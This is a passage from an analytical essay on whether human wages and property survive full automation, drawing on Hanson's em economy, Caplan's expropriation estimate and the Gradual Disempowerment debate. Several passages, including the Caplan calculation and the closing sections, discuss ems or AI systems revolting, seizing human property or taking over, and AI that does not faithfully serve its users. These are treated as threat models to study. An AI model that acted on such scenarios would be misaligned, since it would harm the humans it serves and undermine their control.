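*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reaches a more hopeful result. Restrepo prices human work by the computing power needed to replicate it. If replacing an accountant takes computing power that could otherwise produce $50,000 of goods a year, the accountant can still earn $50,000. Pay stops growing at that level while computing power keeps expanding, so labor's share of income approaches zero. By Restrepo's figures, a brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, and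 the world's computers might eventually reach 10^54. Eight billion people would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

Total wages would nevertheless be higher than before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy has to pay them at least as much on average. Individual workers could still earn less. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them, and the guarantee would fail. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would also expand the supply of these resources.

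Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, expects scarcity to push wages down eventually. AI workers may multiply much faster than the railroads and factories they need, since the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. Innovation could offset this for a long time but not indefinitely, since even 1% productivity growth, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy limit growth. Demand for land to run computers could then raise its price until a person's wage no longer bought enough food. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

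He also answers a common objection based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle implies that humans will have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum price.

Theory alone cannot settle whether full automation raises or lowers wages, as the economist Philip Trammell argued in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). If machines are perfect substitutes for people, adding machines leaves the wage unchanged when doubling all labor and capital doubles output, and lowers it when output less than doubles, perhaps because land is limited. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes, wages can rise even as labor's share of income shrinks. Trammell also disputes how far wages fall in Korinek and Suh's model. He says the wage level depends on which parameter they hold constant as machines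 become perfect substitutes, and that another equally reasonable choice could give almost any wage level.

Hanson's model meets both of Trammell's conditions for falling wages. Its machines are perfect substitutes for human workers, and its exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose low exponents to keep his growth estimates conservative, but they also push wages down. Even if they added up to 1, his cheap computers would lower wages. In another of Trammell's examples, robots and people use the same equipment, and wages depend on what a robot costs relative to that equipment. With Hanson's exponent of 0.5 for capital, wages fall to a tenth when robots become 100 times cheaper relative to equipment.

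Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for economies not too different from today's, because natural resources now earn only a small part of income. Barnett, commenting on the post, said that he and Trammell largely agreed on the conditions for falling wages and that he found those conditions fairly likely. The disagreement is mostly about how far ahead to look. Where machines can fully replace people, human pay cannot stay above the cost of a machine that does the same job. Whether that leaves people poor depends on whether this cost keeps falling relative to the price of food and housing. Hanson assumes it does, but he gives no reason in his model why computers should keep getting cheaper indefinitely.

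### Paid ems and owned AI

Machine workers in Hanson's paper can be free, repaying the loans that funded their creation as the em lawyers do, or they can be property. The production model treats both the same, because clients pay for the work either way and human rivals have to match the price. Owned AI systems that receive no wage can therefore push down human pay just as ems can.

AI systems that need no pay might push the price of work down further. Even the least demanding em lawyer wanted something beyond her $10 running cost, but competition between several suppliers of such AI systems can take the price down to $10. A company whose system had no close rival could charge more, which would also leave human workers better paid.

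Who receives the income depends most on ownership. If em wages settle at $40, an em keeps the $30 above its running costs, minus any repayments for its training. With owned AI, all $30 goes to the owner. Caplan reaches the same result for ems by assuming that "Humans own ems, ems own nothing". The machine workforce could then produce most of the world's output while its owners received everything it earned above its costs. National accounts would record a wage-earning em's pay as labor income and an owned AI's earnings as capital income, even if both did identical work.

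## Whether humans can live off what they own

Hanson expects humans to earn no wages in the em economy but to grow rich anyway, because they own all of it when it starts. In a passage quoted in Caplan's Econlib review, he writes that humans own everything the em economy grows out of, including land, shares, bonds and patents. As a group, they could keep a good part of that wealth and become "the retirees of this new world".

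Hanson explained in 1994 that the money would reach humans through the loans that pay for ems' hardware. If most humans own shares in the lending firms, and repayments take enough of em wages, those humans gain more as investors than they lose as workers. He thought lenders could collect if the law allowed them to lend to a whole clan at once, or to refuse loans to any em whose copies had deliberately defaulted.

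### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage", with a declining fraction of the world's wealth. Fast growth makes both possible. Suppose, for illustration, that humans own everything at the start, that the economy doubles every month, and that human holdings double only every two months. Humans would keep getting richer, but their share of the total would halve every two months.

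| Months | Size of economy | Human wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 0.02% |

After a year humans would be 64 times richer, but their share of total wealth would be one sixty-fourth of what it was. Their holdings would probably grow more slowly than the economy because they spend some of their returns. Hanson also expects selection to favor the em lineages that invest best, and there would be too little time for similar selection among humans.

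People who become 64 times richer can buy more only of things whose prices rise less than 64-fold. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy, a typical human could buy only one sixty-fourth as much land after a year's growth. A reader of Caplan's 2011 Econlib post on robot wages similarly commented that people who own enough land to live on are safe, but everyone else has to pay rent. Hanson expects most ems to live in a few dense cities, which would spare the countryside at first. But a commenter on Hanson's reply to Caplan estimated that with monthly doubling, ems could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years, and would also cover most of the Earth.

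### People who own too little

Hanson's claim is about humans as a group. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, and he expected most of the world's wealth to stay in that form until ems arrived. Ems would then destroy the value of human labor, and someone with no savings gains nothing when savings grow 64-fold.

Hanson has advised people since 1994 to diversify away from wages. He suggested mutual funds, real estate, and new markets in which people could trade part of their future wages for shares. He said anyone who could not diversify should save more. In a footnote, he gave the same advice in case AI came before ems. The advice is of little use to people who already spend all they earn, and people can trade their future wages only while buyers still expect those wages to be worth something. Hanson also predicted that many people would ignore the advice and later demand that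 politicians fix their mistake.

More recently, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson has argued for insurance in the form of assets that pay out if machines take most jobs. Technology firms could buy these assets for their employees, and cities or regions could buy them for their citizens. He puts the cost of insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk at about $300 a year. Because the insurance costs less when the event is less likely, he considers it a wise precaution whatever the odds.

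At fair odds, however, $300 buys a single payment of $30,000, or one year's wages. That payment would have to earn about 100% a year to replace the wage permanently. Such returns are plausible if the economy doubles every month, but with slower growth workers would need far more insurance.

A commenter on Hanson's blog asked why anyone would honor the insurance if the owners of the machines had taken over the government. One reply was that capitalists usually want property rights enforced, so owning capital is safer than trusting voters to prevent starvation. That may be true, but it helps only people who bought the insurance in time.

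A tax on ems, which Hanson preferred to a ban, could support humans who cannot live off what they own. He expected total wealth to grow faster with taxed ems than with none, but he admitted that governments might struggle to identify the people made worse off and have often missed deals that would benefit everyone. He also warned that very heavy taxes might provoke ems to revolt. If many humans have no assets, supporting them might require taxes that heavy, and his preference for a tax would then conflict with his warning.

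### Why ems might leave human property alone

Hanson says workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and because many workers have close ties to retirees. He hopes both reasons will restrain ems, provided they share those systems with humans and keep up social ties.

Ems expect to retire, though not to become human. Hanson thinks their minds become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, and that they can then live off their savings by running slowly. Running slowly costs so little that, by the figures in Alexander's *Book Review*, $10 invested at 1% would support a retired em indefinitely. These retirees would have the same reasons as humans to fear confiscation, and Alexander imagines them as a powerful lobby for the slow and rich.

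In 1994 Hanson compared an em revolt to short people killing all the tall people. Short people could do it if they coordinated, but they have tall friends and might wonder whether blond people would be next. He argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommended letting ems live, work and trade among humans.

In *The Age of Em*, humans live far from the em cities, and typical ems think about a thousand times faster than humans. An hour's conversation with a human would take such an em about six weeks of its own time, unless it slowed down. Shared property law would therefore protect humans better than friendship with ems. But ems could write a law that protects retired ems and excludes humans, much as human governments have often protected some groups' property and seized that of others.

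### Caplan's calculation

Caplan pointed out that ems live through millennia in one human year. Even if each em generation has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculated, the chance per human year is about 40%. He did not state the number of generations, but his result implies about 100:

1 − 0.995^100 = 39%

Hanson replied that Caplan had read more reassurance into his view than he could offer. He had called the retiree outcome "a reasonable hope", but he could give few guarantees and could say little about what would happen after the em era, which would last a year or two. Caplan answered on Econlib that guarantees were irrelevant. His argument implied that ems would probably wipe out humans about a year into the era, and he asked whether that argument was wrong and, if so, why.

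One possible answer is that 100 generations is too many. Hanson expects an em to fit a century-long career into one doubling of the economy, which gives 12 careers a year. At the same 0.5%, the risk varies with the number of generations as follows.

| Em generations per human year | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (implied by Caplan) | 39% | 63% |
| 40 (25-year generations at 1,000 times human speed) | 18% | 33% |
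| 12 (century-long careers) | 6% | 11% |

The calculation also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others. Suppose instead that one em society in 200 would seize human property at the first opportunity and the other 199 never would. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5%, but the cumulative risk stays at 0.5% however many generations follow. The truth is probably in between, since stable institutions tend to persist but wars and new rulers can upset them.

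Caplan's figure of 0.5% per generation is an illustration, and it may understate the risk. With 25-year generations, it means one expropriation every 5,000 years on average, and human governments have seized property far more often than that. Hanson also expects em civilization to be unstable enough to limit the lifespans of slow retirees, and says on his book's website that the same applies to humans. The exact figure is easy to dispute, but Caplan is right that humans would need ems to respect their property for what ems would experience as a thousand years or more.

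Caplan himself does not expect the revolt, because he thinks employers would choose docile ems. Hanson gives different reasons why humans might be safe.

### Rich owners with little control

Caplan also made the opposite complaint, that humans fare too well in Hanson's scenario to be called "marginalized". If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, he wrote, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ever ran a company. He saw no reason to pity the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars themselves.

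Hanson answered that he had borrowed the word from people who objected to humans no longer being at the center of the action. He agreed that humans could "for a while" own most of the em world and decide how to spend its spare resources. But when a reader of Caplan's review suggested that humans would control the ems, Hanson replied that stockholders have little control over public companies today.

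Caplan's comparison also depends on humans keeping a large share. In the illustration above, their share falls below 90% in about nine days and below half after two months. Most output would also not be for humans. Hanson told another reader that a subsistence economy mainly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy and cooling.

Alexander imagined where this could lead, starting with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to soccer practice. The company replaces its workers with robots and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms, because each change raises profits. Then banks run by algorithms replace its human shareholders, and trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies replace its customers.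 If the same happens everywhere, the economy can go on building mines and factories, and perhaps spaceships, without serving any human purpose. Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy" and sees the em world as an early stage of it.

Competition explains why humans would lose their jobs better than it explains why they would lose their wealth. A company that keeps expensive workers loses to one that replaces them, but a company saves nothing by replacing one shareholder with another. Human owners' share of wealth would shrink more indirectly, if they spent their dividends while automated funds reinvested everything.

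### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this kind of worry to AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people. If machines do the work better, that reason disappears, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labor. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI takes over the work, that money goes elsewhere, and companies make things for whoever receives it.

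Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, where they can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the military, and they have less reason to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that taxes AI profits and polices with machines to become more like these states.

Culture also needs human hosts, so ideas that badly harm the communities that hold them tend to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems create and spread most ideas, harmful ones could survive without that check. Hanson's recent writing, as summarized by Kulveit and colleagues, raises a related worry that weaker selection among cultures could let values drift until they do catastrophic harm.

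Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, humans stay comfortable but lose their say over what the economy does. In the second, they cannot meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The table of human wealth and shares shows relative disempowerment, which could become absolute if land prices rise.

One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on its payments, but it no longer depends on their taxes. This is a serious problem for Hanson's plan to tax ems, because the plan relies most on governments when they need their citizens least.

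Both Hanson and Kulveit's group think human labor would lose its value, but they disagree about whether property rights would survive. Hanson expects ems to have their own reasons to uphold those rights, at least for a year or two, while Kulveit and colleagues cite economists who think humans might become too weak to defend their property.

They also have different successors in mind. Ems remember human childhoods, and Hanson thinks most of them would be glad to exist, so a reader who regards them as descendants may not see their rise as a loss. Caplan counts only biological humans as his descendants and cares mainly about what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss if humans could no longer direct resources toward their own ends, even if they still lived as well as they do now.

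If AI arrives before ems, as now seems likely, Hanson's argument that human property would be secure gets weaker. An AI system that does not age has no retirement to protect, and it gains nothing from secure property if it owns nothing. Human owners would have to rely on AI systems doing what they are told.

### Whether ownership keeps people in power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, defends a position on AI close to Hanson's. He agrees that human wages will disappear, but expects humans to keep owning capital and to have AI advisers invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, their pay may fall to subsistence, leaving them unable to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax it at over 50% and give the money to people.

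The second case uses Hanson's wage argument to conclude that human wealth is safe, but it holds only if wages are very close to subsistence. Hanson allows for em wages of up to four times running costs, which would let ems save, and he expects the best savers to multiply. One of Davidson's critics compared AI systems to companies. Competition pushes companies' revenue down toward their costs, but some still make a profit, reinvest it and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence, but thought they might come close.

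Kulveit replied that it is hard to own a slice of everything while the economy is changing radically. The paper cites an essay by Beren Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson answered that AI advisers could pick investments much as venture capitalists do now. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice was. Another commenter noted that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans who are allowed to invest.

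Kulveit's other objection was that property and taxation both depend on the state, which people would have to rely on more heavily. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. The reply was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, and it also applies to Hanson's retirees, because a single confiscation is enough to ruin people who can't go back to work.

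Legal ownership may also stop giving owners any real say. Kulveit's example was Britain's tax office, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king no longer decides how to spend it. A commenter objected that English kings lost their powers by force, since Charles I was beheaded and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. On that reading, the example fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual loss of influence.

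Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either require AI that does not faithfully serve its users or end with a few humans holding most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI serves its users is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't serve them. One of the paper's authors replied that even the powerful might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich for a century and their AI then takes over. Davidson has the better argument about whether every human would lose power, because he asks who would take the owners' property and why the owners would let them. But a small group of owners keeping their property would do little for people who had lived on wages.

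For those people, Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone a one-time grant, which they would be legally required to invest, spending only the returns. Their incomes would then not depend on the government's goodwill each year, although they would still need the government to enforce their property rights.

Davidson also thinks people can leave much of the problem until it appears, because a gradual loss of power gives them time to understand it and respond. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If voters could slow that progress when they saw the danger, Davidson's advice to wait would be reasonable. But in Hanson's scenario the whole era lasts a year or two, so governments would have to hand out the money before the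 era began.
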